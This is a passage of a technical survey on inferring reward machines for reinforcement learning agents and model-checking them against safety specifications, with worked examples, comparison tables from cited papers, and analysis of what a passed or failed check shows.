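*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and lacks only the reward machine. The agent can therefore plan how to produce the sequence each answer requires. STORM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, computes the policy most likely to produce that sequence, or the one that needs the fewest steps on average. If one attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^n$, so a 20% chance becomes almost 99% after twenty attempts. The agent uses STORM here to plan, and no specification is involved.

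Equivalence queries are harder, because no finite amount of acting can show that a machine is right about every sequence. Xu and colleagues let the agent act on the hypothesis and provisionally accept it until the agent meets a counterexample. Rens and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests could be enough given an upper limit on the number of machine states. But an agent that doesn't know the reward machine would normally have to guess that limit, and it would still have to make the environment produce every test sequence.

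Rens and colleagues instead ask a domain expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to earn. If the best policy under the hypothesis would earn less, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it follows that policy. They prove that, in the long run, the agent either earns what the hypothesis predicts or finds a counterexample. They also prove that it eventually learns a machine whose best policy reaches the expert's figure, if that figure is attainable. Neither result requires the whole machine to be correct. In their running example, an agent earns 10 for a treasure map, 70 for then hiring a guide, 95 for the treasure and 180 for selling it. If the agent settles on that route, its learned machine could still be wrong about the reward for buying its own equipment.

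Xu and colleagues compared their method with the SAT version of joint inference. The tasks required four to six events in a fixed order, so they needed machines with about five to seven states.

| Task | Events | Steps allowed | L* | Joint inference (SAT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office 1 | 4 | 1 million | 0.2 million | not solved |
| Office 2 | 6 | 2 million | 1.8 million | not solved |
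| Office 3 | 6 | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Minecraft: hammer | 5 | 400,000 | 190,000 | not solved |
| Minecraft: spear | 5 | 250,000 | 170,000 | not solved |

Each entry is the average number of steps the agent took to find an optimal policy, over ten runs. The paper's introduction describes the smallest improvement as 88.8% faster. That figure appears to be 4.0 divided by 4.5, which would make the saving about 11%. The advantage is clear on the other four tasks, and asking for particular traces seems to help when a task has many steps that an agent exploring without direction rarely completes in order.

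### Noisy and random rewards

These methods assume that the same labels always earn the same rewards. Suppose an agent delivers coffee twice, with the same labels each time, and receives 0.95 for the first delivery and 1.04 for the second. The reward constraint then requires one variable to equal both numbers, which no machine of any size can satisfy. If the two deliveries followed slightly different routes, the solver can find a solution, but only by adding states that link the difference in reward to the difference in route, so the machine grows with every noisy trace.

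Corazza and colleagues loosen the constraint. They assume that the agent knows a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise, such as the stated tolerance of a sensor, and require only

$$x_{\lambda,p} \to |o_{p,\ell} - r| \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, any mean between 0.94 and 1.05 now fits both deliveries. The result is a stochastic reward machine, which has deterministic transitions but draws its rewards randomly around a mean. When a new trace doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries shifting only the means, and it calls the solver for a new structure if that fails. Afterwards it re-estimates each mean as the midpoint between the largest and smallest rewards observed there.

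The algorithm provably converges to a machine with the right average rewards, provided that noise does not hide a real difference. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, a step that always gives a reward of 0.15 and a step that gives none can share one transition, and nothing requires the solver to separate them. This could matter a good deal for a specification about which events earn a positive reward.

The main test was a mining task, in which the agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary. A reward machine with five states describes the task. The new method found the best policy sooner than a simpler approach that replays each counterexample 20 times and averages the rewards. Joint inference timed out while fitting ever larger machines. In a second task, a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, the same trajectory rarely occurred twice,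 so the averaging approach stalled because it could not collect the repetitions it needed. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

Sometimes a reward depends on the random outcome of an earlier event. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an office coffee machine that produces weak coffee 10% of the time. The agent cannot tell when the coffee is weak, and delivering weak coffee earns no reward. In a probabilistic reward machine the transitions are random, so reading {coffee} can lead to the state "good coffee" with probability 0.9 and to "weak coffee" with 0.1.

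Velasquez and colleagues learn such machines with a version of L* whose table holds counts of the rewards observed. Two cells with $N$ and $N'$ observations count as different if the relative frequencies $f$ and $f'$ of some reward satisfy

$$|f - f'| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N'}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{M^3},$$

where $M$ is the total number of samples so far. The test is cautious. With 12,000 samples in all, the agent needs about 5,800 observations of each sequence to tell a delivery that always pays from one that pays 90% of the time. Rare events would need far more patience than that, since the agent must first produce them.

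### Tasks that the agent sees only in part

The agent always knows the environment state in the tasks so far, but often it doesn't, and then the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless to it. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) describes a world with three rooms along a hallway, in which the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1. Since "cookie eaten" is one of the propositions, a one-state machine predicts every reward perfectly, but it doesn't help the agent remember whether it has pressed the button or which room it has already searched.

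They therefore look for a machine that also helps predict what the agent will see next. They call a reward machine perfect if its state $x_t$ replaces the whole history for this purpose:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, x_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reward. The best policy that uses only the observation and the state of a perfect machine is also the best policy overall. For the cookie world, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, cookie in either the red or blue room, cookie in the red room, and cookie in the blue room.

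Fitting these probabilities directly would be expensive, especially when the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues work with labels and only ask which ones can follow which. For each machine state $u$ and label $\ell$, let $N_{u,\ell}$ be the set of labels that came next somewhere in the traces. The search minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log |N_{x_{i,t},\,\ell_{i,t}}|$$

over all traces $i$ and steps $t$, with a limit on the number of machine states. Suppose that the agent is in the hallway and that cookies never lie right at a door. With a one-state machine, six labels can come next: the hallway again, the yellow room, and the red and the blue room each with or without a cookie. That step costs $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the red room, only four remain, and the step costs $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

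The search method is tabu search. It starts from a random machine, evaluates every machine that differs from the current one in one transition, moves to the best of them and never returns to one it has already used. A hundred moves took less than two and a half minutes on a million steps of experience, with 62 parallel processes.

The search was limited to machines with at most ten states, and it found perfect machines in most runs. Agents using them came close to the best policy in the cookie world and in a second world, where a symbol in one room indicates where the agent should go in another. The third world has two locked doors and two keys, and a hand-built perfect machine for it has seven states. Agents did considerably better there when the learning algorithm shared experience between machine states. Four deep reinforcement learning methods, three of which used recurrent networks as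 memory, also received the labels but made little progress in any of the worlds.

With unlimited traces, a perfect machine minimises the objective, but a machine that minimises it need not be perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a counterexample in which a force pulls the agent downwards until the agent presses a button. The button changes how likely each move is to succeed, but not which labels can follow which, so remembering the press does not improve the objective. The search also does not use the rewards. The method fills them in afterwards, as the average observed for each machine state and label. If two histories that earned 0 and 1 end in the same machine state with the same label, the machine outputs a reward between the two, which cannot happen under joint inference.

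Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, infer a transition machine as well as a reward machine. Both read the same labels, but the transition machine outputs the next observation instead of a reward. In their example, an agent must fetch a key, use it to reach a toilet behind a locked door, and then sit on a sofa. The reward depends only on whether the agent has visited the toilet, so a reward machine with two states suffices. Whether the door opens depends on the key, and the transition machine keeps track of that. The algorithm uses state merging to infer the transition machine, adds that machine's state to every observation, and then uses state merging again to infer the reward machine.

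They compared its speed with that of two earlier methods for inferring automata from recorded traces. Hyde and Santos's method uses integer linear programming, and Abate and colleagues' method fits a hidden Markov model.

| Grid | Traces (average length) | Wu and colleagues | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 275 (27 steps) | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
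| 4 × 4 | 500 (124 steps) | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5 | 6,000 (258 steps) | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The gap is too large to be explained by differences in implementation, and the slowest method was partly written in C++, which is faster than the Python used for the other two. The comparison covers only deterministic environments. It leaves out the SAT and L* methods, and it also excludes tabu search because its running time depends mostly on its settings. Within those limits, state merging is clearly the fastest way to learn a machine from a fixed set of traces.

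A learned reward machine can be much smaller when its observations include the state of a separate transition machine. On a 25 by 25 grid with randomly generated rules, the full method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, from either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. When Wu and colleagues left the transition machine's state out of the observations, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000, because it was also encoding which squares were passable.

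The true reward machine on that grid had three states, one more than the inferred one. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the third state ends the episode, so no trace shows how it differs from the others. An agent using the two inferred machines still learned the best policy. Wu and colleagues prove that their method finds the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every machine state, use every transition and contain evidence that distinguishes every pair of machine states. Nobody can confirm from the traces alone that they meet this condition, because checking it requires knowing the true machine.

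The split also makes the result harder to check. The reward now depends on the observation and the action as well as the machine state, and the observation includes the state of the transition machine. A model checker would need both machines and a description of the observations to determine when the agent receives a reward.

### Label sequences that never occurred

The traces determine a learned machine's transitions and rewards only for the combinations of state and label that occur in them. The solver's formula still requires a transition and a reward for every combination. Traces A to D never show an agent that breaks a decoration after fetching coffee, so $o_{u_1,\{\text{decoration}\}}$ appears in no reward constraint, and the solver can set it to 0, 1 or 1,000. All the resulting machines have three states and reproduce every trace, so each is a smallest consistent machine.

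Other methods fill such gaps with defaults. In their 2019 experiments, Xu and colleagues used a state-merging method that sends every missing transition to an extra state with an arbitrary fixed reward. When a transition has too little data, Velasquez and colleagues send it to a failure state. A reader of the finished machine cannot tell these transitions from the ones supported by experience unless the program records which are which.

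More experience closes some of the gaps, but others remain however long the agent trains because the environment never produces the relevant labels. The OfficeWorld map yields nine of the 256 possible labels, and the solver fills in the transitions for the other 247 without data. The two hand-drawn coffee machines of 2018 and 2020 differ on the label {office, decoration}, and no agent on that map could find out which one was generating its rewards. The convergence proof for joint inference therefore guarantees that the learned machine will agree with the true one on all attainable label sequences, meaning those the environment can produce. In the driving task, the inferred machine looked different from the true one and matched it only on those sequences.

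The restriction does not harm learning, because a policy never encounters a label that cannot occur. But a model checker that lets the machine read any label treats all transitions alike, including those the solver filled in arbitrarily. It may report a violation among those transitions, or pass a machine only because the solver happened to choose 0 for them.

Possible but rare sequences are a more practical concern. The proofs cover them only in the limit of infinite exploration, and a well-trained agent explores less and less of what it has learned to avoid. Velasquez and colleagues rebuilt a reward machine from 10,000 episodes of the best policy for the coffee task. The rebuilt machine correctly showed that some deliveries earn nothing, but it had no transitions for decorations because the policy never steps on one.

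## Checking a learned reward machine and what a pass proves

A model checker can search a learned reward machine for rewards that nobody intended, including rewards for label sequences that no trace contains. For a safety property $\varphi$, the natural requirement is that no label sequence that earns the reward may violate $\varphi$. Let $r_k$ be the machine's reward at the last step of the sequence $\ell_1 \ell_2 \ldots \ell_k$, and let $\text{Bad}(\varphi)$ be the set of bad prefixes of $\varphi$. The machine passes if

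$$r_k > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_1 \ell_2 \ldots \ell_k \notin \text{Bad}(\varphi)$$

for every label sequence of every length. This is a containment check, because the sequences that earn a reward must all lie inside the set that the specification permits. It is stricter than requiring that the machine never pay at the moment when a decoration breaks, since it also covers payments made long afterwards.

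### A coffee machine that ignores decorations

Suppose a learner infers a reward machine for the coffee task from the traces of an agent that never steps on a decoration. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that when a policy exploits a known reward machine, its traces mostly follow near-optimal paths and lack diversity.

The traces show that the office gives a reward of 1 after coffee and 0 before it, so the smallest machine has two ordinary states, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and a terminal one, "done". The traces don't show what a decoration does. Suppose the learner's default is that a label without data leaves the machine state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

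The specification is $\Box \neg \text{decoration}$. The automaton that recognises its bad prefixes has two states, "clean" and "violated", and never leaves "violated" once it is there. The model checker runs this automaton in step with the machine and explores the pairs that they can reach, here with one proposition true at a time:

| Labels read | New pairs reached | Reward at the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
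| none | ($u_0$, clean) | – |
| coffee | ($u_1$, clean) | 0 |
| decoration | ($u_0$, violated) | 0 |
| coffee, office | (done, clean) | 1 |
| coffee, decoration | ($u_1$, violated) | 0 |
| coffee, decoration, office | (done, violated) | 1 |

The last row is a counterexample in which the machine gives a reward of 1 to an agent that fetches coffee, breaks a decoration and then walks into the office. The correct machine passes the same check because breaking a decoration moves it to the state "broken", where the episode ends without a reward.

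A pass can also prove very little. A machine that never gives any reward satisfies every containment requirement, so whoever runs the check should confirm that the intended sequence, coffee and then office, earns its reward. The check also misses violations that come after the last reward. In the coffee task the episode ends with the delivery. If it didn't, the agent could deliver the coffee, collect its reward and then break every decoration on the map. The machine would give a reward of 0 for each of those later steps, so the check would still pass.

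### The machine, the environment and the policy

This check uses only the reward machine, not the map, so its result still holds after someone adds a corridor or moves the decorations, provided that the labels are correct and keep their meaning. But a counterexample may be a sequence that the environment can never produce, as with the two hand-drawn coffee machines.

Adding a model of the environment excludes such sequences. A map of 108 squares, three machine states and two specification states give at most 648 combinations, which is still a small search. The counterexample above still holds on any map where the agent can walk over a decoration on its way from the coffee to the office.

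A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such model, and a model built from its experience can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a medical treatment in which a patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 at each step. After the agent has visited certain gene sites in the order 1, 2, 1, 4, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75 instead. A model that records only the agent's position and the current symptoms would give the wrong probabilities, because how the symptoms change depends on earlier visits. The paper's algorithm uses a SAT solver to infer an automaton that tracks whether this switch has happened. The algorithm relies on events that can occur only before the switch or only after it, and the convergence proof assumes that for every wrong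 automaton, some reachable episode exposes the mistake.

Neither of these checks examines what the agent will do. Checking that requires giving the model checker the trained policy. The policy fixes the action in each situation, so only chance affects what happens next, and the result is a probability. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) pairs each environment state with a state of the automaton for bad prefixes. The probability that a policy stays safe is one minus the probability that it ever reaches a "violated" pair. If the environment is known, a model checker can compute this in time polynomial in the number of pairs.

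*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a policy in this way for a model of a Dutch regional blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, daily demand is random, and a neural network decides how many units to order. Training penalized shortages five times as heavily as a full inventory. The tool follows the network's choice in every situation the network can reach and passes the result to the model checker STORM. Within 200 steps, the probability of running out is 2.9% and the probability of a full inventory is 1.1%.

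These figures are exact for the model. The reward function would pass a check that it penalizes every shortage, but that check would not reveal the 2.9%. Random demand may well make some shortages unavoidable, and a manager who knows the figure can decide whether it is acceptable. Gross could also change the policy and check it again without retraining. Replacing medium-large orders with smaller ones barely changed either probability.

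Reward machines are appealing partly because they are easier to check than policies. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that deep reinforcement learning typically produces only a policy and an estimate of its value, both opaque to further analysis, and presents reward machines as a way to bring verifiable models into the process. However, verifying a reward machine gives a result about the agent's incentives, not about the policy it learns.

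### Why the agent can still violate the specification

Consider a reward machine that pays 1 at the office and charges 0.1 for each decoration, without ending the episode. It satisfies the requirement that every broken decoration give a negative reward, whatever labels it reads. Suppose the shortest route to the office takes 10 steps and crosses a decoration at step 5, while a safe route takes 20. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth

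$$0.95^{10} - 0.1 \times 0.95^{5} \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The best policy for this reward crosses the decoration every time, even though the machine penalises every violation. The penalty would have to exceed 0.31 to make the safe route better on this map, or 0.61 if the safe route took 40 steps. Someone who knows only the machine can still choose a penalty that works on any map. The office is at least one step beyond the decoration, so reaching it is worth at most 0.95 at the moment of crossing, which is less than a penalty of 1.

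The containment check would have flagged this machine, because the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end of a sequence that contains a decoration. But containment isn't enough when violations happen by chance. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four corner rooms, A to D, and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire hangs across the direct path from A to B. The robot can avoid it by going from A to B through D and C and then returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the direct path permanently.

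A robot that is out of action completes no more rounds, so no sequence that earns a reward contains the accident. The machine passes the containment check for "never damaged", even when the model checker has a perfect model of the building. To see what the best policy does, suppose that each leg between neighbouring rooms takes five steps and that the repair itself takes no time. A round then takes 20 steps after a successful repair and 30 steps by the detour, and the two plans are worth

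$$\frac{4}{5} \cdot \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\gamma^{30}}{1-\gamma^{30}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ these are about 0.45 and 0.27. The repair is worth at least 20% more at every discount factor below 1. Raising the discount factor would therefore not make the robot cautious, since the robot risks the accident only once and benefits from the shorter round forever after.

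A reward machine that passes the check may also give the agent no incentive to follow the specification. The correct machine for the coffee task gives a reward of 0 both when the agent breaks a decoration and when it wanders until time runs out. An agent that hasn't yet learned to find coffee therefore loses no reward by breaking decorations, and a badly trained agent may never learn to find it.

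Conversely, a failed check doesn't show that the agent will misbehave. If no decoration lies on the shortest route from the coffee to the office, the best policy under the faulty machine never touches one. A pass proves that the machine never gives a positive reward after a violation. That removes one kind of incentive, shown in the 10-step example, where the agent breaks the rule and then collects the reward. This is useful to know about a reward, but it is much weaker than knowing that a policy is safe.

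### Discounted rewards and LTL objectives

One way to try to close this gap is to choose rewards so that the best policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the LTL formula. According to Hahn and colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and others were the first to try this with an agent that learns without a model of its environment. They derived rewards from an automaton for the formula, hoping that maximising discounted reward would maximise the probability of satisfying it. The patrol example is adapted from a counterexample to that scheme. Correct translations now exist, but Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that those using discounted rewards need parameters that depend on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

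This reflects a limit on learning itself. A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if after a predictable number of steps it is very likely to have a nearly optimal policy. No algorithm can achieve this for LTL objectives in general without extra information about the environment. For example, a robot in a safe place might have two actions, one that keeps it there forever and one that lets it fall out with probability $\delta$ at each step. If $\delta$ is one in a million, a thousand trials of each action will give identical results 99.9% of the time. Yet always taking the first action satisfies "always safe" with probability 1, while always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0. However many trials the algorithm runs, $\delta$ could be too small for it to detect.

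Alur and colleagues avoid this by discounting the formula. In discounted LTL, a trace gets a score between 0 and 1. "Eventually $p$" scores $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and "always $p$" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the robot's two actions differ by only about 0.0001 in expected score, so confusing them hardly matters. Their results and earlier ones fit in a short table:

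| Objective | Memory the best policy may need | Computable in a known environment | PAC-learnable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | finite | yes | yes |
| LTL | finite | yes | no |
| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | infinite | open problem | yes |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | yes | yes |

With a single discount factor, any formula can be translated into a reward machine whose discounted reward equals the formula's score exactly. But the score does not measure safety, since a trace that first violates "always $p$" at step 500 still scores 0.993.

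With discounting, the best policy can even violate the requirement. Suppose the only route to the office crosses a decoration, and the requirement is "eventually office, and always no decoration". No policy can satisfy the ordinary LTL formula. The discounted version scores the two parts separately and takes the lower score. The best policy therefore avoids the decoration until the two scores meet, after about 69 steps with $\lambda = 0.99$, and then crosses it, for a score of roughly 0.5.

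Other approaches stop relying on a single discounted sum. Hahn and colleagues rank the logical requirement above the reward, so their robot must first maximise the probability of completing rounds forever, and the discounted reward counts only after that. With this ordering, Q-learning found the patrol that avoids the wire. Goodall and Belardinelli leave the task reward unchanged and train a backup policy whose only goal is to avoid violations. The penalty for a violation is the same however late it occurs. During training and afterwards, the task policy acts only if the backup policy could still keep the risk below a small limit from the resulting state. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. To keep the total risk below 1% over 200 steps, the limit for each step would be 0.005%.

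Unlike a check of the reward machine, this guarantee covers behaviour, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli can guarantee safety from the start of training only if the program knows the environment's transition probabilities. If the program estimates them from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. Without any model, they prove only that the risk estimates eventually converge.

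### What a failed check means

A counterexample shows that the machine rewards a sequence that the specification forbids. The machine may be wrong because there were too few traces or because the learner handled them badly. It may also be right, in which case the environment itself rewards that sequence. These cases need different repairs, and changing the machine until it passes fixes only some of them.

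The easiest first check is to run the stored traces through the learned machine and compare the rewards. If they don't match, the error comes from the learner. An exact SAT method cannot produce such a mismatch, but the tabu search of Toro Icarte and colleagues can, because it averages rewards. If clean deliveries and deliveries after a broken decoration end in the same machine state, the machine gives both the same average reward. The containment check then fails, although the traces contain the information needed to pass it. A noise tolerance that is too wide in a stochastic reward machine can have a similar effect.

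If the machine reproduces every trace, the next step is to see whether the traces cover the counterexample. In the example of the machine that ignores decorations, they do not, because no trace shows a decoration at all. But it isn't enough to look at single transitions. In the earlier example where a decoration cancels all later rewards, there was a stage at which the smallest machine paid for breaking a decoration and then entering the office. The traces determined both of those transitions, and yet nobody had observed the two steps in that order. So the whole sequence has to be tried, preferably in a simulator, and the reward then decides the matter:

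- If the environment pays nothing for coffee, decoration, office, the machine was wrong. The new trace goes into the set, and the learner computes a new machine. This is the loop that software engineers used for models of programs, with a simulator to confirm each counterexample.
- If the environment pays 1, the machine was right and the true reward violates the specification. More traces or a better learner would only confirm this. Somebody has to change the reward, or decide that the specification asks for too much.
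- If the agent cannot produce the sequence at all, the counterexample has no practical importance in this environment, though it might matter in another one.

Collecting more varied traces in advance prevents many of these failures. Some learners depend on it more than others. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) uses machines with one accepting and one rejecting state. Traces that reach the goal must end in the accepting state, traces that hit a dead end must end in the rejecting state, and unfinished traces must end in another state. If the agent never breaks a decoration, the learner gets no traces that link decorations to the rejecting state.

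*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* deals with the lack of variety by generating extra traces from the existing machine, so that the next machine retains what the existing one represented even after the corresponding traces have become rare. This should help if an earlier agent broke decorations and a later one doesn't. It could also preserve a mistake. If the existing machine rewards the sequence coffee, decoration, office, a generated trace may include that reward, and the learner would treat it as evidence.

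### Building the specification into the learner

A learner can take the specification as an input and consider only machines that satisfy it, instead of checking the machine afterwards. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, let a user give the agent advice as finite automata. The advice expresses what the user believes about the reward function and may be partial or even wrong. Neider and colleagues prove that the agent still converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments, well-chosen advice reduced the computation time for learning the reward by up to two orders of magnitude.

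Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*. In their algorithm, LARL-RM, a language model supplies the advice. They call an advice automaton compatible with a reward machine if it accepts every label sequence that ends in a positive reward. This is the same condition that the containment check tests. For example, an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences without a decoration is compatible with a reward machine if and only if the machine passes the check for $\Box \neg \text{decoration}$.

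A SAT solver can enforce compatibility while it searches for the machine. The encoding already has the variables $d_{u,\ell,u'}$ for transitions and $o_{u,\ell}$ for rewards. It needs one more kind, $y_{u,h}$, which is true if some label sequence takes the machine to state $u$ and the advice automaton to state $h$. The variable for the two initial states is true. If label $\ell$ takes the advice automaton from $h$ to $h'$, the constraints are

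$$(y_{u,h} \wedge d_{u,\ell,u'}) \to y_{u',h'}$$

and, whenever $h'$ is a rejecting state,

$$y_{u,h} \to (o_{u,\ell} \le 0).$$

These constraints make the solver carry out the product search for every machine it considers, and they can replace a lot of data. For example, two machine states are enough to fit two traces without decorations, one that earns 1 for coffee and then office, and one that earns nothing for the office alone. With the advice "no reward after a decoration", two states are not enough, because from either state the machine could still reach a reward after a decoration. The solver has to add a third state that every decoration leads to and that the machine never leaves. This is the correct machine for the version of the task in which a decoration cancels all later rewards, and the agent didn't have to break anything to learn it. The same advice also rules out the machine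 in which fetching coffee after a decoration makes rewards available again, which the four traces in the earlier example could not do.

All of this assumes that the advice is true. In LARL-RM it comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues expect it to be wrong some of the time. Their example is a car that has to turn right at an intersection and then drive on to a second one. The algorithm works as follows:

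1. A prompt asks the language model to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and to explain the manoeuvre step by step. Further prompts map the steps to a fixed list of propositions, such as "green light" and "pedestrian", and arrange them into an automaton.
2. The agent then learns as in joint inference, except that each new reward machine must also be compatible with the advice.
3. If the agent earns a positive reward for a sequence that the advice rejects, the algorithm discards the advice and sends the sequence back to the language model, which produces a new automaton. After a fixed number of such requests, the agent continues without advice.

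In two case studies with five runs each, the agent reached the best policy about 30% faster with this advice than without any. If the program kept incompatible advice instead of asking for a new version, learning could take longer than with no advice. Both tasks are small, so these results at best suggest a speed-up.

The convergence proof is more interesting for verification. It treats the language model as an adversary that may always give the worst possible advice. Even then, the agent almost surely learns a machine that agrees with the true one on every sequence the environment can produce, if its episodes are long enough. With $|M|$ environment states, $|A|$ states in the true machine and at most $n$ states in an advice automaton, the required number of steps is

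$$\max\{\,2\,|M|\,(|A|+1)\,n,\;\; |M|\,(|A|+1)^2\,\}.$$

For a map of 108 squares, a three-state machine and two-state advice, the bound is 1,728 steps. The corresponding bound for joint inference was about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$. The advice doesn't account for the improvement, since the second term also equals 1,728 and doesn't involve the advice.

The agent converges to the true reward machine, whether or not that machine is safe. If the environment rewards the sequence coffee, decoration, office, the agent will eventually come across it and collect the reward. LARL-RM will then discard the advice against that sequence, and the next machine it learns will include the reward. The new machine describes the environment correctly. But LARL-RM treats advice as a guess about the reward and drops it when the data contradict it, even if the user meant it as a safety requirement.

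In the second case study, the true reward depended only on reaching the destination, but the language model's first automaton also required the car to pass through a particular intersection. The agent earned a reward by another route, which refuted the advice. A learner required to keep the automaton would have denied the reward for good routes. A conflict between a specification and the data can therefore mean that the specification is wrong.

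A learner could also enforce the requirement regardless of the data. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), for example, includes an optional constraint for prior knowledge in its SAT problem. If such a constraint is strict and a stored trace contradicts it, no machine of any size satisfies the formula, so the conflict is visible. If no stored trace contradicts it, any machine the solver returns will pass a model checker, because the constraint rules out machines that violate the requirement. That pass is no evidence that the environment's reward meets the requirement, and the environment may still give reward for broken decorations.

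The constraint also makes the missing evidence harder to find, because the agent has no reason to look for a reward that its machine rules out. The danger is greatest when someone uses the constrained machine as evidence that an existing reward function is safe, while the agent keeps learning from that function.

Forcing the machine to conform makes much more sense for someone who wants to replace the reward. If the learned machine will supply the agent's rewards from now on, it doesn't matter that the old reward was unsafe, and the containment result applies to the rewards the agent actually receives. It is still worth learning an unconstrained machine from the same traces and comparing the two. Any sequence that only the unconstrained machine rewards points to either a gap in the data or unsafe behavior that the old reward encouraged, and running the sequence in a simulator can show which.

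No study seems to have learned a reward machine from observed rewards and then model-checked it against a separate specification. Existing studies do only part of this. Software engineers checked inferred models of programs, Mallozzi and colleagues checked a reward that a designer had drawn, and Rens and colleagues learned a reward machine but used their model checker for planning. Advice-guided learning comes closest, since it solves the containment problem inside the learner, but it is meant to speed up learning and drops the requirement when the data conflict with it.

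As a result, nobody knows how often learned reward machines fail such checks, or how many of the failures are false alarms caused by transitions the learner filled in. The experiment would take little work in OfficeWorld, where the true machine is known. Researchers could learn machines from traces with fewer and fewer broken decorations and count how often the check gives different results for the learned and true machines.

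### Are the machines too large to check?

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that ordinary LTL objectives are intractable to learn and that the learnable alternatives based on reward machines "lead to extremely large structures", which hinders formal verification. Delgrange cites the translation by Alur and colleagues for this, so the objection is about machines compiled from discounted formulas, not machines inferred from traces.

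The compiled machines can grow large. For a formula of the form "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$", the machine tracks both parts and must give a reward equal to whichever score ends up higher, so its state includes the gap between the two scores so far. The construction divides this gap by $\lambda$ at every step and drops the lower-scoring part once the gap reaches 1, because that part can no longer catch up. If $\lambda = 0.99$, one part is ahead by a single reward of 0.01, and neither part receives any more reward, the gap takes 459 steps to reach 1, and the machine has a separate state for each step. For "until", the states contain sets of sets of such gaps.

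Those 459 states all behave identically, though, so a standard minimisation algorithm would merge them into one. The machines' size after minimisation is an open question, because neither Delgrange nor the main text of Alur and colleagues gives any sizes.

Reward machines learned from traces have been small. Most of those described earlier had at most ten states, and the largest had 218. Checking the largest against a two-state specification, with all 256 OfficeWorld labels, involves about 112,000 transitions, which a model checker can search easily.

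These figures come from small tasks and from learners that look for the smallest machine, so they don't show that machines for realistic tasks would stay small. But the learner will probably reach its limits before the checker does. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of machine states, while the SAT version of joint inference already failed on four of five tasks with five to seven states. The number of labels is a more serious problem for the checker because it doubles with every proposition. With 20 propositions, the 218-state machine would have over 450 million transitions if the checker listed every label separately, so the checker would need to group labels by conditions such as "office and not decoration".

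Size is a greater obstacle for the other two checks because they multiply the machine by the environment. Delgrange also criticises training a policy first and verifying it afterwards, because the result may no longer hold when the environment or the goals change, and proposes that agents continuously verify a learned model of the world as they update it. In one example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never encountered use the same route. A verified policy or environment model would be out of date as soon as the forklifts appeared. A containment check on the reward machine alone would still hold, but it would not show whether the robot takes the shortcut.

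## Learning reward machines from demonstrations, 2025–2026

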